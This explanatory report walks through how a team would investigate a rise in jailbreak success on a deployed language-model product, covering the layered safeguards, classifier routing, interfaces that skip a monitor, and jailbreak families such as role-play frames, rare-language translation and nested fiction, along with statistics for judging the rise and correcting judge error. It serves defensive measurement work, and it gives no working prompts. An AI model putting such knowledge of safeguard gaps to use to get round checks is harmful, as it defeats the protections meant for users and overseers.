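# Investigating a sudden rise in jailbreak success in a deployed language-model product

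## What is a jailbreak success rate in a live product, and what can make it rise?

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a language model to give help its rules forbid, such as working instructions for malware or a weapon. No developer has eliminated jailbreaks, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), some broadly reusable ones will probably exist for any model based on deep learning. People who run a product on such a model usually measure how often jailbreaks work by the jailbreak success rate, which is the share of recorded jailbreak attempts that a judge counts as successful. Researchers call this the attack success rate. The judge is a person, a classifier or a prompted language model that reads the exchange afterwards and decides whether the attacker got forbidden help.

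Most jailbreaks in circulation have two parts, which *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls the exploit and the payload. The exploit is the reusable part that defeats the safeguards, such as a role-play frame or an unusual encoding. The payload is the forbidden request. An exploit that works with almost any payload is a universal jailbreak. Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreaks seen in the wild are universal, because attackers can share and reuse them. Five hundred successful attacks on a product, each asking for something different, may therefore all use the same exploit.

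### The path of one request

The same forbidden request, sent inside a well-known role-play exploit, can fail from one account and succeed from another because a chat product checks the account before any model processes the text. OpenAI, for example, applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers high-risk and a looser one to security researchers and biology organisations it has vetted. It can also suspend or ban an account.

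The text then goes to the input classifier. This is a safety classifier, a separate model that screens prompts or responses in the live product and can block them. Running a strong classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so developers often put a lighter one in front of it. In the production system that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes, a light first stage scores the traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second, stronger classifier. The whole system refuses 0.05% of production traffic. A small shift in the first stage's threshold would change which traffic reaches the second stage.

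If nothing blocks the user's prompt, the product adds its system prompt before it. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, often including topics to decline, and the operator can rewrite it in an afternoon without changing the model. The model reads both prompts together and either refuses or answers. Its tendency to refuse comes from training, and developers now train models against known kinds of jailbreak.

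If the model answers, an output classifier screens the response, and on some systems the screening starts before the response is complete. OpenAI runs classifiers on the model's internal activations in higher-risk uses. When they detect a worrying pattern, the system pauses the text being sent to the user while it runs another check on whether the content is harmful.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines success across this whole chain. An attack succeeds only if the prompt passes the input filter, the response passes the output filter, and a judge finds that the final output meets the harmful goal. Success rates measured this way can differ greatly from those for the model alone. One attack in the paper succeeded 99% of the time against the small open model Mistral-7B without filters, but OpenAI's moderation filter flagged nearly all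 of its prompts at the input. Filters can also miss harmful requests or flag harmless ones. On requests without a jailbreak, LlamaGuard caught 96% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones, while PromptGuard flagged every request, harmful or harmless.

Finally, the product logs the exchange, ideally with the model version, the route the request took and the scores from each classifier. Attacks can't be counted without this log. Later, a detector searches it for conversations that look like jailbreak attempts, and the judge scores those, or a random sample if there are too many. Neither the logging nor the judge blocks attacks. In some products the same underlying model serves as both output classifier and judge, which makes the measurement less reliable because the model will tend to miss the same harmful answers in scoring that it missed in the live product.

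Whether a safeguard runs on a request can depend on which interface the request came through. For example, OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for actions outside the user's instructions on most of its interfaces, but not on its older Chat Completions interface. That monitor is aimed at the model's own misbehaviour, not at jailbreaks, but any safeguard can have the same kind of gap.

### What the fraction counts

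Written out, the measure is simple:

jailbreak success rate = judged successes ÷ recorded attempts

Neither number is observed directly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates the judge's verdict from the "oracle" criterion, which is roughly what an expert would decide by applying the written policy. The team cares about the expert's verdict, but the dashboard shows the judge's, so the reported rate can change just because the judge's errors change.

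The denominator of the success rate is the number of attempted jailbreaks, which has to be estimated. Attackers do not label their messages, so a detector has to guess which conversations were attempts. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, spread over most of 2023, and did not update it. Within nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% because the attacks had changed. If the judge scores only what the detector finds, a missed attempt is left out of both the successes and the total. Missed attempts are likely to be the unfamiliar ones, which may well be the ones that work, so an outdated detector can make a product look safer than it is.

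False alarms also distort the rate. Harmless requests far outnumber hostile ones, so a detector that wrongly flags just one harmless request in a thousand will record 10,000 false attempts over ten million harmless requests. The judge scores nearly all of these as failed jailbreaks, which lowers the rate. If an engineer then improves the detector so that it stops flagging harmless requests, the rate rises even though attackers and defences have not changed.

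The team also has to decide what counts as one attempt. If a user sends the same prompt fifty times and gets through once, the success rate is 2% when counted by message and 100% when counted by goal. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a request with a 1% chance of working on a single try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. They also sent plain harmful requests, with no exploit, to Llama 2 7B Chat fifty times each at a high randomness setting, and got at least one judged success on 83% of them. Either way of counting is defensible in a live product, as long as the team uses the same one for both weeks it compares.

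The success rate also counts every successful jailbreak equally, although some unlock only minor misbehaviour and others a wide range of dangerous help. Forty successes of the dangerous kind can matter more than four hundred minor ones. Anthropic notes that the field has no agreed framework for describing a jailbreak's severity.

### Why a benchmark score is a different number

In a benchmark, researchers choose the attacks, run them against a fixed configuration and count the results. In OpenAI's static jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra, for example, attacker models wrote prompts designed to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI ran them against the new model with the production safeguards off. OpenAI warns that the earlier models' scores on these prompts do not represent how those models perform on real traffic.

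If the attacks, the settings and the judge all stay the same, a change in the score has to come from the model or from random variation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap that large between two versions from one developer is good reason to suspect that the model was swapped whenever the success rate in a live product changes.

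A live rate has no such control, because the attackers pick the attacks, notice what works and tell each other. Piet and colleagues describe a process of discovery and diffusion, in which a few people find a jailbreak and many adopt it later. A live rate can double in a week while every benchmark score stays flat, because the benchmarks do not contain the prompt people are now sharing. Piet and colleagues write that testing on providers' real traffic would be the most accurate way to study this, but privacy restrictions rule it out for them, so they built their dataset from public sources.

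Benchmark scores depend on how an attack is set up and how its success is judged. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) found in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that the success rate of a single attack method varies substantially with its settings, such as the number of conversation rounds. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating harmful requests unchanged scored 100% when the check only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model judged the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. A team therefore learns almost nothing about how well its product is doing by comparing a live rate of a few percent with a published score of 50%. The useful comparison is with the same product's rate a week earlier, measured the same way.

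### An invented product and four explanations

Consider an invented product, a general-purpose assistant with all the layers described above. Its judge scores every recorded attempt. Over two consecutive weeks the dashboard shows this:

| | Recorded attempts | Judged successes | Jailbreak success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline week | 20,000 | 300 | 1.5% |
| Next week | 24,000 | 840 | 3.5% |

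At the old rate, 24,000 attempts would have produced 360 successes, which leaves 480 more to explain. Between the two weeks, the company shipped a new model version, an edited system prompt and a new API route through which other companies' software could send requests to the assistant. All three changes came before the rise, so timing alone cannot show which of them caused it, or whether any of them did.

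The rise may be a measurement error, with no change in how often attackers actually get forbidden help. Someone may have updated the judge or the detector, or the new model version may word its answers differently, causing the unchanged judge to misread them.

A rise in the success rate may also come from a change in who is attacking and how often. If skilled attackers make up a larger share of the traffic than they did a week earlier, the overall rate goes up even though each technique works as often as before. More traffic alone does not raise the rate. With 20% more of the same attackers making the same attempts, it would stay at 1.5%.

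A new bypass is a newly found jailbreak that defeats defences that have not changed. This can happen even when a product has lost none of its old protection. In testing Astra, OpenAI replayed historical jailbreaks and found no material loss of protection, but its search for new techniques found additional ones that did get help with developing software exploits. OpenAI then added mitigations for those techniques.

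In a defence regression, a change to the product lets attacks that used to fail succeed more often. Any of the three changes in the invented product could have done this. The new route might skip a classifier, or the edited system prompt might have lost a sentence that was blocking more attacks than anyone realised. A regression does not always show up in the rate. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a misapplied setting at Anthropic kept the bioweapon classifiers off contractor traffic for eleven months and also switched off the logging.

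More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and one can lead to another. For example, a new model version might be weaker against an old role-play exploit, which is a defence regression. Users notice and post about it, which attracts more attackers and changes the traffic. Meanwhile, the judge, tuned on the previous version's answers, wrongly counts some of the new version's answers as successes. An investigator who stops after finding the judge's errors will have explained only part of the 480 and left the regression unfixed. It is therefore useful to estimate how many of the extra successes each explanation accounts for.

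The order of the steps depends on how much effort each takes and what it can rule out. The team first checks whether chance or a change in traffic could produce the rise, then has people re-read a sample of the attacks judged successful to see whether they really were. If these checks don't explain the rise, the team limits the harm while the cause is still unknown. It then groups the successful attacks by exploit and uses these groups and a stored set of past attacks to tell a new bypass from a defence regression. Finally, it traces the responsible change, repairs it and tests whether the repair worked.

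## Could chance or a change in traffic explain the rise?

A jailbreak success rate moves a little every week even when nothing has changed, because the recorded attempts are only a sample of what attackers might have sent. In the invented product, the rate rose from 1.5% to 3.5%. A two-proportion test compares that two-percentage-point rise with the difference that chance alone would usually produce.

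The calculation begins with the standard error of each week's rate. This is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate the team would see if it could go on collecting attempts forever under the same conditions. For a rate p measured on n independent attempts:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

That comes to 0.086 percentage points in the baseline week and 0.119 in the next. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares two rates by adding the squares of their standard errors and taking the square root, which here gives 0.146 points. Dividing the rise by this figure gives a z-score of about 13.7. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when z is above about 2, which happens by chance roughly one time in twenty, whereas chance would essentially never produce a z of 13.7.

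Miller prefers a paired test when two models answer the same questions, because pairing cancels out differences in difficulty. Each week of live traffic contains different attempts, so investigators have to use the unpaired test.

### Attempts from the same account

The z of 13.7 is too high because the formula treats all 44,000 attempts as independent, but attackers work in bursts. Someone who finds a role-play frame that works will send it again with small changes and mostly succeed, while someone with a bad prompt may fail forty times in a row. Forty attempts from one account therefore carry much less information than forty attempts from forty accounts.

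Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of attempts per account, and ρ is the within-account correlation, the share of variation in outcomes that lies between accounts. If ρ is 0, attempts from one account are no more alike than attempts from different accounts. If ρ is 1, every attempt from an account has the same outcome.

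Suppose the invented product records 40 attempts per account, with a correlation of 0.1 between attempts from the same account. The design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, so the 20,000 baseline attempts carry as much information as about 4,080 independent ones, and the next week's 24,000 as much as about 4,900. The standard error grows by a factor of √4.9, and z falls from 13.7 to about 6.2. Chance alone would still produce a gap that large less than once in a billion comparisons.

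The correlation may be higher than 0.1, so a team should measure its own. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as about 407 independent ones. Clustering had a much larger effect in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions built from each underlying rule. Its design effect was about 40, which raised the margin of error from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5. Miller found that corrected standard errors on popular benchmarks were between 1.1 and 3 times the naive ones.

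In the invented product, the most extreme clustering is a correlation of 1. The team would then have only 500 independent accounts in one week and 600 in the next, and z would still be about 2.2. So if every account makes 40 attempts, no amount of clustering can make the rise look like an ordinary fluctuation.

But real accounts are not equally active. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, follows the usual advice that the average cluster size is a reasonable approximation when sizes differ. That advice suits study participants who each write a similar number of texts better than attackers. If one account had sent a tenth of each week's attempts, with the rest spread evenly and the correlation still at 0.1, the average would still be 40 attempts per account, but z would drop to about 2.6.

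Resampling whole accounts avoids this problem. An analyst draws 500 accounts at random from the baseline week, allowing repeats, and keeps all the attempts from each. The analyst does the same with 600 accounts from the next week, subtracts the baseline success rate from the later one, and repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives a plausible range for the size of the rise. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library with a function that resamples clusters in this way. Five hundred accounts are plenty for this method, but a handful of API customers would be too few. In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per person and fewer than 20 people, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so less than 90% of the time.

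If the team uses the formula instead, it should estimate the correlation separately for each week. Pooling the weeks counts the rise itself as variation between accounts, which exaggerates the correction. In one comparison in *Who Gets Named*, pooling raised the design effect from 3.83 to 5.35.

Some dependence will still remain, because attackers adapt their prompts and share them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each to the last reply, has run only one trial. A prompt posted on a forum can also reach hundreds of accounts in a day, which makes those accounts resemble each other. A team could treat everyone using that prompt as one cluster, and z might then become quite small. Dismissing the rise for that reason would be a mistake, because the team wants to catch the spread of a working prompt.

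### Ordinary variation from week to week

The test above uses only two weeks of data, so it can't show whether this product's rate often jumps for reasons unrelated to its defences, such as school holidays or a popular video about jailbreaks. The team needs a longer history to check that, and the standard tool is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart introduced in 1924.

A control chart for a proportion plots each day's or week's rate against the long-run average, with limits three standard errors above and below that average. For a week of 24,000 attempts and a long-run average of 1.5%, the limits are 1.26% and 1.74%. A point outside the limits is a signal to look for a specific cause.

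With counts this large, the limits are often too narrow. The textbook chapter *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* illustrates this with twenty weeks of data from emergency departments in England's National Health Service, where staff saw about 95% of patients within four hours. Each week had roughly 280,000 attendances, so the usual limits were only about 0.12 percentage points from the average. The weekly figures ranged from 94.6% to 96.2%, and most fell outside those limits. A chart with limits based on the week-to-week changes showed nothing unusual.

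David Laney's correction widens the limits to match the process's actual variation. The analyst first expresses each week's rate as a number of standard errors above or below the average, then takes the average size of the change from one week to the next and divides it by 1.128. The analyst then multiplies the three-standard-error distance between the average and each limit by this factor. If the weekly changes are no larger than sampling alone would produce, the factor is close to 1 and the chart barely changes.

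In the invented product, the design effect of 4.9 would imply widening the limits by a factor of 2.2, which puts the upper limit at about 2.0%. The factor would have to exceed 8.5 for a week at 3.5% to fall inside the limits. If the weekly rate varied that much, the product would already have shown several large swings, and the team would presumably remember them.

Control charts are worse at catching slow changes. According to *Looking for Signals on SPC charts*, the three-standard-error rule works best for shifts of at least 1.5 to 2 standard deviations, and smaller ones can go unnoticed for long periods. Extra rules help, such as one that signals when the rate stays on one side of its average for unusually long. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* describes a simulation in which two rules of this kind caught 885 of 1,000 sustained shifts of two standard deviations and raised 73 false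 alarms in 1,000 stable series. Each added rule will catch more real shifts but also produce more false alarms.

### Watching many categories at once

Most teams also chart the rate for each type of harm, language or interface, and more charts mean more false alarms. A stable, normally distributed series crosses its limits by chance about once in 370 points. Bzik (2024) calculates that a factory taking 360 measurements a day would average nearly one false alarm daily, with only a 38% chance of a day with none. A team that charts 40 harm categories on each of nine interfaces every day makes the same number of checks.

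Small counts also make false alarms more likely. If the invented product's baseline attempts were spread evenly over those 360 charts, each would receive about eight a day, and two successes would cross the upper limit. At a steady success rate of 1.5%, chance alone would cause this on about 0.6% of charts each day, or roughly two false alarms a day. Weekly totals, or fewer and broader categories, would be more useful.

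Bzik recommends setting limits wide enough that people can investigate every alarm, but narrow enough to catch a dangerous shift. Chandrahas offers two formal corrections. Holm's method compares the smallest of 360 p-values (the probabilities of seeing a gap at least that large by chance) with 0.05 ÷ 360, the next with 0.05 ÷ 359, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of alarms that are false, which is less strict and probably better suited to daily monitoring.

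Either correction has to cover every comparison the team made, including those it never reported. An engineer who scrolls through 360 charts and tests only the one with the biggest jump has still made 360 comparisons. Chandrahas re-examined a published ranking of nine language models, corrected for all 36 possible pairs, and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant. The invented product's overall rise, with a z of 6.2, would easily remain significant after either correction.

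Bzik points out that related measurements often move together because they share a cause or a measuring fault. If jailbreak success jumps in twelve harm categories on the same morning, the jumps probably have a single cause, and a good first check is whether the judge or the logging was updated.

### More API traffic or a higher API rate

After ruling out chance, the team can ask how much of the rise comes from a change in where the attempts arrive. The invented product already received some API traffic before it gained the new route, and the API figures for the second week combine that earlier kind of traffic with traffic from the new route.

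| | Baseline attempts | Baseline rate | Next week's attempts | Next week's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App | 16,000 | 1.0% | 14,000 | 1.0% |
| API | 4,000 | 3.5% | 10,000 | 7.0% |
| Total | 20,000 | 1.5% | 24,000 | 3.5% |

The API's share of attempts grew from 20% to about 42%, and its success rate doubled. In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to separate the effects of such changes. In *Estimating group-specific contributions to differences between demographic measures*, Paglino describes the method's classic use, which is to divide the difference between two populations' death rates into a part due to age structure and a part due to mortality at each age.

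The order of the steps in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) suits this case. The analyst first changes the mix and holds the old rates fixed:

(14,000 × 1.0% + 10,000 × 3.5%) ÷ 24,000 = 2.04%

The shift towards the API would therefore have raised the overall success rate from 1.5% to 2.04% even if every defence had worked as well as before. That shift accounts for 130 of the 480 extra successes. The other 350, or 1.46 percentage points, come from the higher success rate on the API.

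These shares depend on which cause is credited with the overlap, since the 6,000 additional API attempts arrived on a route that had also become easier to attack. The symmetric version of the method in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) divides the overlap equally, which would assign 221 of the extra successes to the mix and 259 to the rate. The earlier split, which assigns 350 to the rate, is more practical for an investigation because that many successes would disappear if the API's rate went back to 3.5% and the traffic stayed as it is.

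Without this split, a team can reach the wrong conclusion. If the API's rate had fallen to 3.0% while its traffic grew in the same way, the total would still have risen from 1.5% to 1.83%, although no route had become easier to attack. This is related to Simpson's paradox, in which the pattern in the total differs from the pattern within each group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* opens with an example in which a medical treatment has the same 50% success rate as no treatment overall, but does better among both men and women.

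The API's own rise needs a significance test too. Its z is about 9.0 if attempts are independent, and about 4.1 with the design effect of 4.9. But one API account can carry a whole company's traffic, so the assumed average of 40 attempts per account may be far too low for the API. At a within-account correlation of 0.1, z would fall below 3 if the average were above about 82, and below 2 if it were above about 200. The team should count the API accounts before drawing strong conclusions about the API's rate.

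The jailbreak success rate on the API can also rise without its defences getting weaker. Skilled attackers may have moved there from the app, or new customers may have brought users who try harder. Splitting the data by interface cannot distinguish these changes in traffic from a change in the defences. Splitting it further by account age, customer or language can reveal some of them, until the groups become too small to compare.

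### Faults in the count

The arithmetic so far assumes that the log is accurate. One common fault is an undercount of attempts, which inflates the success rate. For example, if an engineer moves the logging step behind the input classifier, the log no longer includes the attempts that the classifier blocks, which are the easy ones and nearly all failures. If 8,000 of the baseline week's 20,000 attempts had gone unlogged for this reason, the same 300 successes would have produced a rate of 2.5% instead of 1.5%. A change in the detector can have the same effect.

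Failures missing from the log can't fully explain the rise in the invented product, because the number of judged successes also rose, from 300 to 840. Missing failures could still hide a surge in traffic. At the old success rate of 1.5%, 840 successes would take 56,000 attempts, so the log would have to be missing 32,000 failures. The team can check by running the old detector on both weeks and by charting successes per million requests of all kinds, since the total number of requests doesn't depend on the detector.

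The numerator and denominator must also count the same thing. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response judged harmful. That is 1.2% of prompts, but readers can't calculate the rate per response from the published numbers. In a live product, a pipeline update could start counting successes by message while still counting attempts by conversation, which would make the rate jump.

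Several other faults are quick to check:

- Duplicate logs. When a response times out, the client's software may send the request again and the system may log both copies. Forbidden help tends to be longer than a refusal, so duplicates can pile up among the successes. Counting unique request identifiers shows how many there are.
- Red-team and test traffic. Internal testers send attacks they already know to be strong, and they are busiest around a launch, which is when the invented product's rate rose. Their accounts need a label that keeps them out of the user figures.
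- One very active account. An account with 500 attempts and 480 successes could produce the entire rise, since the rate without it would be 360 ÷ 23,500, or 1.5%. Recomputing the rate without the ten busiest accounts takes minutes. If the rise disappears, the team still has a real attacker to deal with, but no evidence that the product became weaker for everyone.
- Late data. If blocked requests reach the log a day or two after the others, the newest week will look worse than it was. The fair comparison is with the baseline week as it stood the same number of days after it ended.

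### Retries

Some dashboards show the share of users who got through at least once, and retries alone can raise it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a user who tries 10 times has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries 90 times has about a 60% chance. A higher message limit or a button that regenerates an answer could therefore multiply the per-user success rate while the per-attempt rate stays at 1%.

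The formula is only a rough guide because, according to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, it may not describe adaptive attacks or requests of differing difficulty. Attackers who learn from each refusal will succeed more often than it predicts. Differences between users, however, make it overestimate how many succeed. If half the users had a 2% chance per attempt and the other half had none, the average would still be 1%, but after 90 attempts each, only about 42% of all users would have succeeded.

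A change in the model's settings can also raise one of the two rates without the other. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 answers to each of 100 harmful prompts under 49 different settings of Llama 2 chat models. The share of prompts with at least one success rose steadily with temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, while the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. At higher temperatures, many prompts that had almost never worked gained a small chance of working, which was often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

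A team should therefore track both rates, along with the number of attempts per user. If the per-user rate and the number of attempts rise together while the per-attempt rate stays flat, people are trying more often, and limits on repeated attempts may help more than a change to the model. In the invented product, the per-attempt rate more than doubled, so extra retries at the old success rate can't explain the rise. The team needs a log of every attempt, with its account and settings, to make this comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the data earlier researchers had logged was not detailed enough to reanalyse.

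## Are the recorded successes real successes?

The calculations so far assume that the judge's verdicts are correct, but nobody has read the 840 answers that the invented product's judge counted as successes in the second week. Some will turn out to be evasions or nonsense, and some of the answers it counted as failures will contain help the product should have refused to give. If the judge made these mistakes at the same rates in both weeks, the rise is real, although its measured size is wrong. If the error rates changed, there may have been no rise.

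A judge's true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of real successes it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts it counts as successes. Precision is the share of its recorded successes that are real.

### How judges decide, and how they go wrong

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases. It counts an answer as a success if the answer contains none of them, so it passes unhelpful answers that don't use a listed phrase. It also misses answers that include a refusal phrase but then comply. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compares this method with two others on eight attacks, using 50 harmful requests and three small open models. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. The keyword judge counted 144 of the 150 cases as successes (96.0%), a trained classifier counted 94 (62.7%), and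 a language model following a scoring rubric counted 4 (2.7%). The attack ranked first of the eight by keyword and last by rubric. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

A trained classifier learns from answers that people have labelled or compared, so it tends to do well on similar answers and may do badly on unfamiliar ones. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested the classifier from HarmBench, a widely used jailbreak benchmark, on 596 answers with human labels. It caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless (83.5% precision). Other classifiers miss harmful answers. The one in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found no successes for an attack built on nested fictional scenarios, while the rubric judge found 56 in 150.

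Many teams instead give a general-purpose language model a short instruction to decide whether an answer complies with the harmful request. This is easy to set up and change, but the results vary a lot between models. The three small open models that Gao prompted had a precision of 81% to 94% but caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. Gao did not tune the instructions, and a stronger model would probably miss fewer. The framing around an answer can also change the model's verdict, even when the harmful content stays the same.

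A rubric makes the judge answer narrower questions. The one in the translation experiment comes from StrongREJECT, a benchmark designed to stop counting empty answers as jailbreaks. The judge first decides whether the answer is a refusal, which scores zero. It rates any other answer from 1 to 5 on how specific it is and from 1 to 5 on how convincing it is, and a formula averages the two ratings and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. A success needs more than 0.5, so an answer rated 3 on both scores exactly 0.5 and fails. But a specific, convincing answer can still be wrong, and the judge may well count an invented recipe as a success. The researchers also had no human labels to check their rubric judge against, so the true success rate for the translation attack may not be 2.7%.

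Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six published judges on two sets of human-labelled answers, using the same underlying model for the five that need one. The best was JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives one overall verdict, did worse. Only 73 of the 330 answers in the second set were real successes, so false alarms made up a large share of the answers it flagged, and its precision was 64.7% despite an accuracy of 85.5%. The team that built JADES also built the first set, so the two may share assumptions about what counts as a success. Mu therefore gives more weight to results that hold on both sets.

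A judge that breaks the decision into parts can still make many errors. The industry consortium MLCommons built one that looks for a refusal, decodes any encoded text, and then separately scores whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it helps someone carry it out. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that this judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones. It was still the best of the candidates they tried. They had tuned it to keep misses low, which tends to produce more false alarms.

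*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse results. Four published judges did only slightly better than chance on average when checked against 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. The sample was unusually hard because another judge had already flagged every answer in it, which removed the easy refusals. The results also provide little evidence about missed jailbreaks, since nobody labelled the answers that the first judge had passed as safe. Taking a vote among several judges did not solve the problem, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

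Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of success. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* looked for an intention to comply, so they counted malware as harmful even if it would never run. A rubric that rewards specific, convincing help would give a vague attempt at the same malware a low score. The product team has to settle such cases in a written policy before anyone starts reviewing answers, because otherwise it cannot tell a judge's mistakes from differences of opinion.

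### When two weeks' rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and each is measured validly. The second condition fails when a judge errs differently on the two sets of answers, even if it is equally accurate on both. In their example, attacks succeed exactly half the time on each of two systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each, but it reports a success rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. Those figures follow if the judge counts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures as successes on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second.

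They also cite real cases. Researchers testing an attack noticed that Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, gave safe responses in a distinctive style that their judges often misclassified as compliance. This rarely happened with other models. In the same work, a rule-based judge put the attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT put it at 64% and 36%. Which of the two models appeared safer therefore depended on the judge.

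Success rates from two different weeks are comparable only if the team used the same definition of success and the same way of counting attempts in both. If someone edited the policy on Wednesday so that partial help now counts as a success, the two rates measure different things, even though they come from the same product and dashboard. Correcting for the judge's errors won't fix that.

The judge's errors can change for several reasons. An engineer may have edited its instructions or moved its threshold. If the judge runs on a model hosted by another company, that company may have updated the model without notice. Even an unchanged judge might misclassify some of the new model version's refusals as compliance, for instance if they discuss the topic at length and offer a safe alternative, while the old version refused in a single sentence. A new exploit that produces oddly formatted answers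 could also cause errors.

Maple and colleagues faced a similar problem when they compared two releases of their benchmark. Attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers by 19.8 percentage points in the earlier release and by 7.57 in the new one. They declined to read the drop as evidence of safer models, because they had changed the models, prompts, attacks and judge between releases.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

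A team that knows its judge's error rates can work back from the reported rate to the true one. The judge records a success when it catches a real one or wrongly flags a failure, so:

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

If every attempt failed, the judge would still report a success rate equal to its FPR, so the formula subtracts the FPR first. It then divides by TPR minus FPR, because each real success that replaces a failure raises the judge's expected count by that amount. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues adapt it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes the judge does better than random guessing, meaning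 its TPR is higher than its FPR.

Suppose the invented product's judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% in both weeks. The true success rate is then (1.5 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1), or 0.56%, in the baseline week and (3.5 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1), or 2.8%, in the next week. The true rate therefore rose to five times its old level, while the rate on the dashboard rose to 2.3 times its old level.

If an update to the judge between the weeks had raised its FPR from 1% to 3%, the second week's true rate would be (3.5 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3), or about 0.57%. Attackers would have been getting forbidden help about as often as before, but the dashboard would have shown the same rise.

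| | FPR stays at 1% | FPR rises to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| True rate, baseline week | 0.56% | 0.56% |
| True rate, next week | 2.8% | 0.57% |
| Judged successes, next week | 840 | 840 |
| Real successes among them | 607 | 124 |
| Precision, next week | 72% | 15% |

Two percentage points of FPR can matter this much because nearly all attempts on a live product fail. With almost 19,900 failures in the baseline week, an FPR of 1% produces 199 false successes, about twice the 101 real ones the judge catches. Lee and colleagues show that an uncorrected rate is too high whenever the true rate is below FPR ÷ (FPR + the share of real successes missed). This judge has an FPR of 1% and misses 10% of real successes, so the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9%. A live product with a true rate of a percent or two is well below that, so its dashboard will usually show too high a success rate.

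Gao's simpler correction for judges that flag too much is to multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision. This works if the precision comes from the same answers as the rate. It fails if a team measures precision once and keeps using it, because precision depends on how common real successes are as well as on the judge. In the invented product, precision rises from 34% (101 of 300) to 72% (607 of 840) even though the judge doesn't change. Applying the baseline precision to the second week would give about 283 real successes instead of 607. The corrected rates would also show the same 2.3-fold rise as the dashboard, because multiplying both rates by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged.

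A precision figure taken from a published test can be much further off. Gao's figures imply that about 45% of the 596 answers were harmful and that the HarmBench classifier's false positive rate was about 16%. With the same error rates on the invented product's baseline traffic, the classifier's precision would be about 3% instead of the test's 83.5%.

TPR and FPR do not depend directly on how common successes are, but they can change with the kind of answer being judged. In the MLCommons figures, the judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses and caught 83.6% of hazardous ones. If those rates held everywhere, it would flag at least 37.9% of any set of answers. Yet the benchmark's overall rate of unsafe responses under attack was 18.65%, which the formula converts to an impossible true rate of about −42%. The error rates came from 859 labelled answers to attacks built on 15 prompts, while the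 benchmark used 264 prompts and a smaller panel of models. The judge evidently flagged a much smaller share of safe answers on the benchmark than on the labelled set.

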